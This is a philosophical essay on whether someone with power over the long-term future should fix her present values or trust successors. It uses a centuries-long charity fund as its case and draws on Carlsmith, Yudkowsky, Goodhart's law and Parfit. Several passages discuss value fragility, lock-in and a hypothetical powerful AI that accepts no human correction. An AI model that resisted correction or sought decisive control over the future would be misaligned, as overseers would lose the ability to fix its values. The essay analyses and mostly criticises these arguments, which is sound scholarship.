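# Trusting one's own present judgement or other people's with power over the future

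## The choice between deciding now and leaving it to others

People who can shape the long-term future have to decide whose judgement will govern it. The founder of a charity or the drafter of a constitution can try to make their present values determine what happens later, or they can leave the decision to people they will be unable to direct. The choice involves both ethics and the theory of knowledge, because it depends on what is worth wanting and on whose opinion about that deserves belief. Nineteenth-century writers debated it as a problem about wills. It has come up again among longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority, and among people who worry about what advanced AI would do with the values its makers give it.

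### A charter for a fund that lasts for centuries

Suppose a woman puts a large fortune into a fund meant to last several centuries and drafts three versions of its charter. She thinks relieving suffering, in both people and animals, matters more than anything else money can buy. In the fixed draft, she orders the trustees to spend on relieving suffering and forbids any amendment. In the open draft, she tells them to spend on whatever they judge best. In the divided draft, the trustees choose the projects, a separate body can block them, and the aims can change only if both agree. She will never meet most of the people who will run the fund, and she doesn't know what they will care about.

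Benjamin Franklin tried something close to this in a 1789 codicil that left a thousand pounds to the town of Boston (Swett, *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*). Franklin himself decided that for the first hundred years the money would be lent to married craftsmen under twenty-five. The managers, who were the town's selectmen and the ministers of three churches, would then spend £100,000 of the proceeds on whatever public works they thought most useful, and lend out the rest for another century. After that, the inhabitants and the state government would get everything with no instructions, as Franklin was "not presuming to carry my views farther."

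The rigid part worked badly as time passed. Good borrowers found better rates elsewhere, and by the end of the first century almost nine in ten of those who still borrowed from the Boston fund defaulted, leaving their co-signers to pay, according to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017). Boston stopped lending in 1886. The management clause also failed. The city's aldermen claimed to have succeeded the selectmen, but a court ruled in 1903 that they had not, and it appointed nine managers the next year. The unrestricted part went more smoothly, at least in Philadelphia, which had a matching bequest. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* records a gift of $850,000 there at the end of the second century, which went into a building campaign that included an IMAX theatre.

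Franklin's picture of credit markets and town offices went out of date, but nobody in the story came to think that helping young craftsmen was a bad aim. So the story doesn't show that a founder should fix nothing in advance. The harder problem for the founder is whether to fix aims.

Founders Pledge (2020), a charity whose members commit money to good causes, ran into that problem when it proposed a fund that might invest for centuries or even millennia. The charity wanted a legally fixed objective, in purely moral terms, that would guard against drifting values and still leave room for new moral insights. Its starting idea was "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", wherever and whenever they exist. That wording leaves the trustees to decide what counts as a benefit and which beings are sentient, which is most of what people would argue about, even though it sounds fixed. The fund opened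 in 2021 as a special trust under British law, with a five-person committee. *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (Founders Pledge, 2024) gives its size as about £1.99 million.

### Four kinds of trust

Whether the founder should trust her trustees depends on what she would be trusting them about. She might trust their beliefs about facts, such as which medicines work, or their moral judgement about what matters more once everyone agrees on the facts. She might trust their motives, meaning that they will honestly try to do good with the money and won't steer it to their relatives. She might also trust them with power, which means letting their decision stand.

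A person can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A trustee can know everything about malaria, care sincerely about the fund, and still think that the pain of animals counts for nothing. In *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*, Foley (2001) draws one of these distinctions by separating the question of whether a speaker is sincere from the question of how much a sincere speaker's opinion should change ours. A speaker can have either honesty or good judgement without the other.

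*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reviews earlier research on workplace trust and reduces the reasons for trusting someone to ability, benevolence and integrity. Each can vary without the others. A mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no attachment to the junior colleague who confides in him. Ability covers the founder's trust in factual beliefs fairly well, and benevolence covers part of her trust in motives.

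Moral judgement fits less neatly. Mayer and colleagues count people as having integrity when they stick to principles that the truster finds acceptable. That's a sensible test for an employer, but it judges people by the truster's present values, and the founder is trying to decide whether hers should be the standard. If she trusts her successors' moral judgement in any strong sense, she has to accept that they might be right when they reject one of her principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, competence can include moral skills, such as knowing what it takes to be honest or caring, and a person can be reliably kind to us while lacking the values that we think trustworthiness requires.

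How much to trust someone and how much power to give him are separate questions. The founder could think a trustee wise, informed and decent and still refuse to give him sole control of the fund, because he may change, make one enormous mistake, or have a successor who lacks those qualities. She could also give some power to people she hardly trusts, provided somebody can stop them. Mayer and colleagues point out that people often cooperate without trust when a third party will punish cheating.

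### Trusting what nobody can correct

Most trust can be withdrawn if it proves misplaced. An employer who hires a bad manager can find out and dismiss him, which limits the harm to what he did in the meantime. The founder cannot dismiss her trustees once she is dead. They are then uncontrolled others, agents who will act on their own judgement and whom she cannot direct or correct. Her later self is also an uncontrolled other. If she leaves the charter open to revision in her lifetime, she is trusting a seventy-year-old whose opinions she can only guess at.

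Philosophers and organisational researchers both put this exposure near the centre of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that we would not need to trust people if they were guaranteed to do what we rely on them to do, and that past some point, the more we monitor them, the less we are trusting them. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". An employer can trust a manager a little at first and add more as evidence comes in, but the founder must do all her assessing of trustees two centuries away beforehand.

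The same point takes a severe form in the debate about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, claims that a supremely powerful machine that accepts no human correction would be safe only if it wanted exactly what we would want on reflection. The philosopher Carlsmith replies in *An even deeper atheism* that hardly any human being would pass that test either.

This counts against the fixed draft as much as the open one, because nobody can correct a clause that forbids amendment. If the founder distrusts her successors and writes her own values in permanently, everything depends on her being right on the day she signs. The divided draft is meant to require less advance trust in anyone, by giving people who will still be alive some power to correct it. Franklin's fund, for example, survived its lapsed managers because a court could replace them.

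### My interests and my judgement

Insisting on one's own judgement is different from selfishness, though it can look similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines ethical egoism as the view that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. The founder is plainly no egoist in this sense, since she is giving her fortune away for the benefit of strangers. Yet in the fixed draft, her own values settle the outcome whatever anyone else wants. She claims that her view of the good should decide, and that view may be concerned entirely with the good of other people.

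The opposite combination is just as possible. A man who cares only about his own health and does whatever his doctor tells him puts his own interests first but trusts his doctor's judgement over his own.

The founder wants suffering relieved, but satisfying that desire doesn't by itself make her self-serving. If satisfying any desire were self-serving, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades would be as selfish as one who pushes somebody else onto it, since both do what they most want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this view as trivial. Desire theories of self-interest are more plausible when they count only self-regarding desires, such as a desire for one's own pleasure, and the founder's desire isn't one of those.

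In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) compares egoism about interests with egoism about belief, which she calls epistemic egoism, and distinguishes degrees of each. An extreme epistemic egoist holds that the fact that someone else believes something is never a reason to believe it. A strong epistemic egoist will take other people's word once she sees that they are reliable, but thinks she has no obligation to. A weak one thinks she is obliged to take their beliefs into account when she has evidence that they are reliable. In the case of the charter, an extreme egoist about moral judgement would be unmoved if every trustee for two hundred years disagreed with her, unless one of them could prove the point to her from premises she already held.

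Zagzebski notes that it's hard to find a philosopher who endorses extreme egoism about interests, while many have endorsed extreme egoism about belief. That's decent evidence that people treat interests and belief as separate questions. Zagzebski thinks all three grades of epistemic egoism are incoherent. Her argument starts from self-trust, by which she means relying on one's own faculties without independent proof that they work.

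In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill praises donors who leave property for public uses, but objects to those who found a school and dictate for ever what it shall teach. Without faulting their motives, he argues that nobody can know what doctrines will be fit to teach centuries after their own death, so the law should enforce such terms only if a suitable authority can keep revising them.

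### Moral truth, reflection and lock-in

The trustee who thinks that animal pain counts for nothing may be mistaken, or he may just have different values from the founder. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants or thinks, so one of the two is wrong, just as someone can be wrong about the age of a rock. Moral antirealists deny that such truths exist. In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith described the kind of antirealism that concerns him most by contrasting values with mathematics. We tend to expect that advanced alien civilisations would come to agree with us about mathematics, because everyone is responding to the same structure. On this antirealist view, values have no such structure behind them, and what is valuable for an agent depends on that agent's own psychology.

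An antirealist can still change her mind for good reasons. She can reflect, which here means revising her values by learning facts, hearing arguments and removing inconsistencies. The founder might notice that she cares about distant strangers but ignores people not yet born, find no difference that seems to matter, and extend her concern. But Carlsmith argues that a creature that began by caring only about paperclips could reflect just as carefully and still care only about paperclips, with a more refined opinion about which bent wires count. The other possibility is convergence, in which different people reach the same values after reflection.

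The founder's choice depends heavily on whether there are moral truths. If there are, and people slowly get better at finding them, her successors may know things that she doesn't, and the open draft looks wise. If there are none, later values aren't closer to the truth than hers, and she can't assume that a change in values is progress. But moral truths might exist without people finding them, and people might come to agree without any such truths because their minds are similar.

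Lock-in is an arrangement of values or power that later agents cannot undo. The fixed draft is openly meant to achieve this, though a fund supervised by a court falls well short of it. Lock-in can also happen without a founder. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) mathematically models people and AI systems that learn from each other, and defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. The outcome depends on (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where *N* is the number of agents and the two λs measure how far the humans and the AI systems trust each other. At 0.9, the simulated groups moved toward the truth. At 1.0 they still did, but grew overconfident. At 1.1 all fifteen runs settled on a false belief. This is only a model, but it suggests that deferring to others isn't automatically the open-minded choice, because too much mutual trust can trap a group in an error.

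Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes up the common objection that the effects of our actions wash out over long enough periods. If they do, the founder's wording will make no difference in the end. In response, a companion post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists developments that could make present choices last, including a global concentration of power, institutions that advanced AI enforces, and the first immortal beings. Its author isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes.

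### Where the main answers put the trust

The founder could trust only her present self, with the values and beliefs she has now. Carlsmith describes this position as the limit of a line of thought, but does not hold it. She could tie the fund to whatever humanity would want after reflection, which asks her to trust a process that nobody has yet carried out. She could let her successors decide on their own terms, as The Spectator would have advised in April 1847, when it argued that the earth belongs to the living and that a dead owner's property should serve the interests of the living. Or she could divide power so that nobody's judgement is decisive, including her own. Carlsmith remarks that people mostly live this way already, because checks and balances keep our neighbours from becoming all-powerful dictators, whether or not we would like what they did with that power.

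## The argument for trusting only one's present self

A founder who trusts only her present self needs some reason to think that everyone else, including herself at seventy, would do badly with the money. In January 2024 Carlsmith assembled the most extreme reason available from ideas that were already common among people who worry about AI. His essay is discursive and partly joking, but its reasoning can be divided into steps fairly easily. In those steps, "I" is whoever makes the argument.

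1. Agents with very powerful technology will steer the long-term future, and they will push it as hard as they can towards whatever they value.
2. Value is fragile. A future pushed that hard towards values slightly different from mine would be worth almost nothing by mine.
3. Everyone else's values differ from mine, at least slightly.
4. Reflection won't close the gap. Nothing objective steers it, so people who start in different places end in different places.
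5. So I can't trust anyone but myself with the future.
6. My own values will change too, at least slightly, and often for reasons that have nothing to do with better reasoning.
7. So I can't trust my later selves either. My values at this moment should have decisive weight, which means that they settle the outcome whatever anyone else wants.

Carlsmith's examples for step 6 include reading a book, falling in love and having indigestion.

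### What Carlsmith and Yudkowsky believe

Carlsmith does not endorse this argument, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But he claims that Yudkowsky's picture of AI leads somewhat toward its conclusion, so anyone who accepts the picture should know which premise they would reject. He thinks they have plenty of options, since every premise is open to question.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates step 2 from step 4. People might all reach the same values after reflection, even though any small difference in final values would be ruinous. Or they might reach different values and still be quite happy with one another's futures. Each of us should dread everyone else's ideal future only if both steps hold. Carlsmith's own guesses about other people are fairly hopeful. He expects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He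 would also be unsurprised to find the futures that various people would choose after reflection "pretty great" by his own lights, though he admits that he pictures them only hazily, so this is weak evidence.

Carlsmith instead endorses a position he calls humanism, which he compares to people keeping a campfire alight together in a universe that doesn't care about them. He values strength and control when they serve something worth protecting. In his lecture, he accepts some deliberate influence on the values of future agents, within ethical limits. He also warns there against rejecting a claim merely because somebody could use it to justify frightening behaviour, so the unpleasantness of step 7 isn't enough to refute the earlier steps.

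In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits its goals, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. He is happy to imagine a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, as long as that inheritance is intact. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed aiming AI at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Anyone who accepted step 5 would have to reject that proposal, because it makes other people's values a large part of the standard.

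### Losing a single value

*Value is Fragile* supports its thesis with three imaginary minds, each with nearly all human values but missing one. The first has no sense of boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, across as much of the universe as it can reach. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third is possible.

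Yudkowsky rejects the natural objection that any sufficiently clever mind would notice how pointless the repetition was. He argues that it seems pointless only to a creature that dislikes repetition. Most minds that wanted as much as possible of something would explore for a while, settle on the best option found so far and then repeat it.

Yudkowsky writes that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but that "not every single blow will shatter all value". Elsewhere, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, he makes the bolder claim that if you start mutating an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI builds from it falls off rapidly. Step 2 needs something like the bolder claim, because few of our neighbours lack boredom altogether. Some people do come close to Yudkowsky's examples, though. Carlsmith has friends who would accept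 endless repetition of the best experience, or life in a machine that gave them perfect experiences but no contact with reality. If they still thought so after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to count them as hardly better than a machine that wants paperclips.

### When a good measure goes bad

The general argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two forms that matter here. In regressional Goodhart, a measure correlates only imperfectly with what we want. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a worse team than he hoped for, but probably not a terrible one. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation takes us outside the range of cases in which the measure and the goal were correlated at all. This is hard to predict, because the measure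 worked well in every case anyone had looked at.

In Carlsmith's version of the argument, which he calls imprecise, my values and a stranger's may agree on the ordinary choices we both face, but a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger space of possibilities, where that agreement breaks down. If a world is the best possible one by the stranger's values, that is then no evidence of how good it is by mine. I should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, and most of those are worthless to me.

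The mathematics supports a weaker claim than this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. If enormous gaps are common enough, pushing the measure can be useless or even harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and finds a case that contradicts Carlsmith's inference that we are left with a random world if the correlation vanishes at the extremes. In this case, the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. As someone pushes the measure higher, the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining options shrinks towards zero, yet the goal keeps rising. With a variance of 4 for the goal and 1 for an independent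 gap, options that score above some very high level *m* on the measure deliver about 0.8*m* of the goal on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example with the opposite result. The goal averages 1 overall, and the gap is occasionally gigantic, which happens where there is very little of the goal. As the selection gets stricter, the average amount of the goal among the surviving options falls towards zero. With one choice of settings, doubling an already very high cut-off divides that average by about four. Nobody has measured whether two people's values are related like the bell curves or like this example. Step 2 is true only if the bad case holds for all small differences, and Goodhart's law alone doesn't establish that.

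### Ten units of joy and truth

A small example shows what kind of difference is harmful. Nora has ten units of resources to divide between joy, *j*, and truth, *t*, where truth means that people's lives are in contact with reality. She values an outcome at the square root of *j* × *t*. Her best option is an even split, which has a value of 5.

Suppose that Tom controls the resources and ignores truth completely. If he starts with one unit of joy and nine of truth and shifts one unit at a time to joy, Nora will approve of his first few moves. Her value rises from 3 to 4 at two units of joy, then to 4.58, 4.90 and 5 at three, four and five. Up to that point, every move is an improvement by both his measure, joy alone, and hers. But he keeps going, and her value falls to 4.90 at six units, 3 at nine and zero at ten. An observer who had only seen splits with less than half in joy would have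 had no reason to suspect him. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes the same general pattern in systems that optimise only some of the things people care about, where trades that are worthwhile at first become counterproductive because each further unit gained is worth less or requires a greater sacrifice.

Now suppose that Tom cares about both things and multiplies them as Nora does, but gives them unequal weight. He maximises *j* to the power 0.6 times *t* to the power 0.4, so he chooses six units of joy and four of truth. This leaves Nora with 4.90, a loss of 2%. Her loss is larger when Tom's weights are more unequal.

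| Tom's weights on joy and truth | His choice of joy and truth | Nora's value | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 5.00 | none |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 and 4 | 4.90 | 2% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 and 2 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 0 | 100% |

Tom optimises perfectly in every row, but he ruins things for Nora only when he cares very little or not at all about truth. The argument therefore depends on how two people's values differ, and a difference alone isn't enough to support it.

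Someone can care about everything Nora cares about and still not be safe for her to trust. Suppose that Tom keeps the weights 0.6 and 0.4 but adds where she multiplies, so he maximises 0.6*j* + 0.4*t*. A unit of joy is then always worth more to him than a unit of truth, so he puts all ten units into joy. With no truth, the result is worth nothing to Nora. The same would happen with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. In ordinary life the two of them might never notice the difference, since both want more joy and more truth, but he thinks enough joy can make up for any amount of delusion and she doesn't. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result in general terms. Even when an agent's goals include every attribute that matters to people, wrong trade-offs between those attributes can drive human value to the lowest feasible level. How low that is depends on which combinations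 of attributes are feasible, and it need not be far below the best.

One person can lose much more than the other. At Nora's even split, additive Tom gets 5 out of a possible 6, so he would lose about 17% under her rule, while she would lose everything under his. A small concession from him would prevent most of her loss. If he gave up one unit of joy, she would get 3, or 60% of her best, and his own score would drop only from 6 to 5.8.

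A slightly wrong measure is always safe if its error is small on every possible outcome. Suppose Tom's scores and Nora's never differ by more than ε. If Tom chooses a single outcome, it will be at most 2ε worse by Nora's scores than her favourite. This is because Tom scores his choice at least as high as her favourite, and replacing his scores with hers changes each of the two by at most ε. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves the corresponding result for an agent that acts repeatedly. The loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If no step is worth more than 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a best possible total of 100.

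This is reassuring only if the scores stay close on outcomes that nobody has yet seen. Tom's additive scores are far from Nora's on the all-joy outcome, which he gives 6 and she gives 0. A defender of step 2 should say that other people's values are likewise close to mine in familiar cases and far from mine in unfamiliar ones. That is a substantial claim about people, and it needs evidence.

### Generated faces and human values

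Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, thinks the evidence points the other way. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observes that one could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet programs that have learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though children drawing from memory do. She suspects that forgetting boredom is a similar mistake, made by writing down human values from memory, and that a system that learns values from plenty of examples would go wrong in much smaller ways. She also can't think of a slight difference in values, such as valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, that would be an absolute disaster.

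Grace is writing about AI, but her comparison also applies to people. She suggests that we may pick up our values partly from examples. If so, most people raised among other people will have the main components and differ in emphasis. That would put Nora and Tom in the upper rows of the table.

I think the comparison shows that learned values can be close to the original in typical cases, but it doesn't show what happens to them under pressure.

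The comparison is less helpful for judging the effects of extreme optimisation. A face generator produces typical faces, but searching all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest might well produce something nobody would call a face. An agent that optimises the whole future is closer to that search. So Grace gives a good reason to think that other people's values are near our own, but much less reason to think that they would stay near under extreme optimisation. Her question about slight differences may also have an answer, since adding where somebody else multiplies looks like a slight difference on paper but could lead to very different results.

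Some real moral theories agree about ordinary choices but disagree about extreme ones. Carlsmith's example is classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering. They often read the same blogs and agree about most charities. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share track through a city and then end in opposite suburbs.

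That pair changes how the fragility claim applies to the founder. Carlsmith points out that people who care mainly about preventing suffering have much less to fear from a random future, because a universe of rocks or paperclips contains no suffering. She is partly like this. Trustees who wasted her fund on paperclips would disappoint her, but trustees who thought that animal pain counts for nothing could do far worse by using the money to expand factory farming. She has reason to fear trustees who differ from her on particular values, but not to fear them just because their values differ slightly from hers.

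### Reflection with nothing to correct it

For step 4, Yudkowsky contrasts values with beliefs. Someone with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back". Nothing similar happens to a mind whose goals are slightly off, so it can make them perfectly consistent in many different ways. Yudkowsky is talking about AI, but Carlsmith asks what part of this doesn't apply to us. On reflection, classical utilitarians might split into sects, each valuing only its own slightly different idea of the most perfect pleasure. Partiality could also stop people's values from converging, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

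Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence, but permanent divergence is also an empirical hypothesis. Moral antirealism makes divergence possible but doesn't show that any two given people will diverge.

### How hard would anyone push?

Step 1 assumes that whoever has power will keep rearranging the world until it is the best possible by their values. Carlsmith doubts that all sophisticated agents would behave like this. Some motives, such as keeping a promise, aren't quantities to maximise. With others, an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the available resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. Grace adds that no physical creature can fully maximise anything, because the calculations are intractable. She also notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's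 success in unforeseen ways.

How hard someone can push for their values before doing harm depends on how far those values are from other people's. An agent that wants paperclips will make very little that people care about, even if it pursues them half-heartedly. But two people with similar values will usually favour similar things until one of them pushes very hard, so the closer other people's values are to mine, the more step 1 has to assume. Step 1 could still be true. Carlsmith observes that the most resource-hungry part of an agent's values may eventually determine how it uses most of its resources, however modest the other parts are. He also asks why anybody would choose a less optimised world if that just means a worse one by their own standards.

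### Unlimited power and population growth

Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining any agent with unlimited power. A dictator of the universe who pursues one set of values to the limit is frightening, whoever it is. Carlsmith recommends caution about judging our neighbours by how much we'd like the results if they had such power, which ordinary checks and balances keep out of their reach.

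A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay raises a related objection about population growth. Every birth adds someone with different values and reduces my share of the world's power. If that were enough to make the future worse for me, I should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, even on purely selfish grounds. The commenter doubts that the smaller world would be better and concludes that an argument with this implication needs revising or rejecting.

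This works well against the loose idea that people with other values are a threat simply by existing, but it doesn't refute step 5 as stated. A new baby gets a tiny fraction of the world's power and grows up under the same laws as everyone else, whereas step 1 is about agents who could take everything. The commenter partly allows for this, saying that newcomers who were warlike or formed a coalition against everyone else could be very bad.

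Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's later post, describes an entirely selfish man. The rest of humanity doesn't share his aims and has billions of times his power, but laws, moral norms and ordinary respect mostly lead people to leave him and his small share of the world's resources alone. He does fairly well by his own values. He would do badly if one person who cared nothing for him held all that power, so the example supports Carlsmith's diagnosis.

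Having several powerful agents isn't enough unless at least one of them cares about what I care about or has some reason to respect my share. Carlsmith imagines a universe divided among makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is hardly better than one with only paperclips. Whether anyone with power does so depends partly on the rules people make for living with different values.

The power of the founder's trustees is far from unlimited. They'll spend some money each year, under a court's supervision, in a world with many other charities. If their values differ from hers, the fund may do much less good than she hoped, or even some harm. The argument gives her no reason to think that the future as a whole will be worthless.

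### From the person to the moment

Step 6 is hard to deny, because everybody changes a little. Carlsmith jokes that the present moment must become dictator immediately, but is gone by the time anyone has asked whether the equipment is ready. This is a practical problem for the founder, who needs minutes to read her charter, seconds to sign it and years to see it take effect. Her present self depends on later selves to finish the job, and under step 7 she can't trust them. She could lodge the deed with a lawyer so that she can't change her mind, but then she would have to trust the lawyer.

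This makes step 7 useless as advice, though it could still be true. Someone might believe, without contradicting herself, that none of her later selves is trustworthy and conclude that the future is lost.

A worse difficulty is deciding which values count as hers. Carlsmith defines the fragility claim in terms of the values people would have after reflection. Reflection takes time, so her later selves have to do it. If she lets them, she allows others she doesn't control to revise her values. Otherwise she is left with her values at this instant, which probably contradict each other in places, and Carlsmith notes that it's unclear what optimising contradictory values would mean. Grace thinks one person could plausibly reach different values depending on arbitrary details of the reflection. If so, there may be no single set of reflective values for the present self to protect.

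The founder's written instructions are also only a measure of what she wants. "Relieve suffering" seems a reasonable instruction for a charity with a modest budget, but trustees with unlimited power could follow it by painlessly ending all life, which she presumably doesn't want. If value is as fragile as step 2 claims, she should fear her own instructions nearly as much as she fears her successors.

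She could reply that the woman who finishes signing the charter is close enough to the one who started. That's sensible, but in saying so she admits that small differences in values can be harmless. Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. A friend who agrees with the founder today may be closer to her present values than she will be at seventy. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this parallel between other people and oneself at other times.

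## Ethical egoism and the claims of one's later selves

The parallel between other people and one's later selves is a problem for ethical egoists. They care about other people's interests only as a means to their own, yet they usually give their interests at seventy as much weight as their interests today. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is very hard to defend these two attitudes together. The founder isn't an egoist, but the dispute matters to her because, to trust only her present self, she has to treat both "me" and "now" as special.

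### The case for putting oneself first

One argument for egoism is that each of us knows our own wants and needs better than outsiders do, and that people who meddle in others' lives tend to do it badly, so everyone should look after themselves. Nobis replies in *Ethical Egoism* that this isn't really an egoist's argument, since it recommends self-interest on the ground that everyone would gain, and doubts that feeding starving people counts as meddling. The premise that we know our own wants best is reasonable when a man of thirty chooses his dinner, but much weaker when he makes decisions that will affect him at seventy. He has to guess what he will want then, and an aunt who is already seventy might guess better.

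The novelist Ayn Rand is the best-known source of an argument for egoism from the value of a person's own life. Nobis summarises it as the claim that other moral theories can require people to sacrifice their interests for strangers or abstract standards, whereas egoists recognise that each person has a life to live for their own sake. A dissertation, *Toward a truer understanding of ethical egoism*, defends a related picture of the egoist as someone who seeks things of value to build a good life and has no particular desire to exploit people. But if everyone has a life to live for their own sake, that is a good reason not to sacrifice people against their will and a poor reason for me to think that only my own life should matter to me.

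The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a better case for egoism, though he wasn't an egoist. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism quotes, he said that common sense takes "the distinction between any one individual and any other" to be "real and fundamental". My toothache hurts me and not you, and I have only one life. Sidgwick didn't see how anyone could prove that this distinction isn't also fundamental to what a person should ultimately aim at. But he thought impartial benevolence was as rational as self-interest, so when the two conflicted, he believed there was no answer to which one a person had more reason to follow.

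The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers several readings of Sidgwick's passage and finds a gap in each. If Sidgwick means that people have separate histories and memories, utilitarians agree, and they still count everyone's happiness equally. If he means that selves are not all secretly one, he shows that individuals are separate but not that this should affect what anybody does. If he means that my own point of view is a natural one to judge from, my family's and my country's seem just as natural. Even so, a person can fairly demand a reason from anyone who asks them to give up their only life for the general good. Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting reasons*, later argued that there are truths, though imprecise ones, about how impartial and self-interested reasons compare. On this view, impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but people often have sufficient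 self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse overall.

### What an egoist wants from the far future

An egoist need not think well of her own judgement. If she is bad with money, she should hand her savings to somebody competent, and if she expects to ask for them back and gamble them away, she should make the arrangement irrevocable.

Whether an egoist cares what happens in five hundred years depends on what self-interest is. If it's the quality of a person's experiences, nothing that happens after her death can matter to her. An egoist in the founder's place would then be indifferent between the three charters, and would more likely keep the money than sign any of them.

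Parfit describes another theory, on which a life also goes better when the person succeeds in what they tried to do with it. Suppose a man works for fifty years to save Venice, and a flood destroys the city after he dies. On this theory, his life went worse than it had seemed to, because his work was in vain. If he had only wished Venice well, the flood would have made no difference to how his life went. So the founder could have a selfish stake in her fund for as long as it lasts. But her stake is in the fund relieving suffering, and for that she may need trustees who know more than she does and can act on what they know.

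### Wanting other people to be egoists

The Australian philosopher Brian Medlin objected in 1957 that egoists can't want other people to do what egoists say everyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a similar worry with the example of a hockey game that has one seat left. Suppose Anna and Ben would both benefit from going. If Anna is an egoist, she has to judge that Ben ought to take the seat, although she wants it herself. Her best reply is that this is odd but consistent, since a player can think that her opponent would be wise to attack and still hope that he doesn't.

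If Anna accepts this reply, she has good reason to keep her theory to herself, can hardly blame Ben when he fails to follow it, and can't use it to justify herself to him. These problems may mean it isn't a moral theory at all, so the entry advises egoists to fall back on rational egoism, the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for themselves, whatever morality requires. Parfit calls this the self-interest theory, and it's his main target.

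The philosopher James Rachels compared egoism with racism. He argued that racists favour their own group without being able to point to a difference that justifies it, and that egoists favour themselves in the same way. Nobis finds this convincing. An egoist can answer that some distinctions need no further defence. If I spend money on people because they have blue eyes, anybody will ask why eye colour matters, but few people ask why it matters that something will make me better off.

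This explains why I may give my own welfare some extra weight, but egoists need the much stronger claim that a drowning child's danger gives me no reason to pull her out unless I'd gain by it. Most people are surer that this claim is false than they are of any argument for egoism.

### When everyone does what is best for themselves

Medlin's objection works because egoists get in each other's way. Parfit asks whether this makes egoism self-defeating, and distinguishes two senses of the term. A theory is directly individually self-defeating if a person who successfully follows it is certain to do worse, by the theory's own standard, than if he hadn't followed it. It is directly collectively self-defeating if everyone in a group is certain to do worse by that standard when they all successfully follow it than when none of them does.

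Egoism can't be directly individually self-defeating, because following it successfully means doing whichever of the things I can do is best for me. But it can be collectively self-defeating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the police question two partners in a crime separately and neither can influence the other's choice.

| | You confess | You stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| I confess | 10 years each | I go free, you get 12 years |
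| I stay silent | I get 12 years, you go free | 2 years each |

Confessing saves me two years whatever you do. I get ten years instead of twelve if you confess, and none instead of two if you don't. The same is true for you. So if we both do what is best for ourselves, we serve ten years each, and if neither of us does, we serve two each.

Parfit doesn't think this refutes egoism. Each prisoner did the best he could for himself, since he would have served longer by staying silent. The harm he suffers comes from the other man's selfishness. Egoism applies to everyone, but it's a theory of what each individual has reason to do and isn't meant as a code for a group. If egoists had to choose a code for schools to teach, they should vote for some version of ordinary morality. This also makes Medlin's objection less puzzling, since an egoist has excellent selfish reasons to want other people not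 to be egoists.

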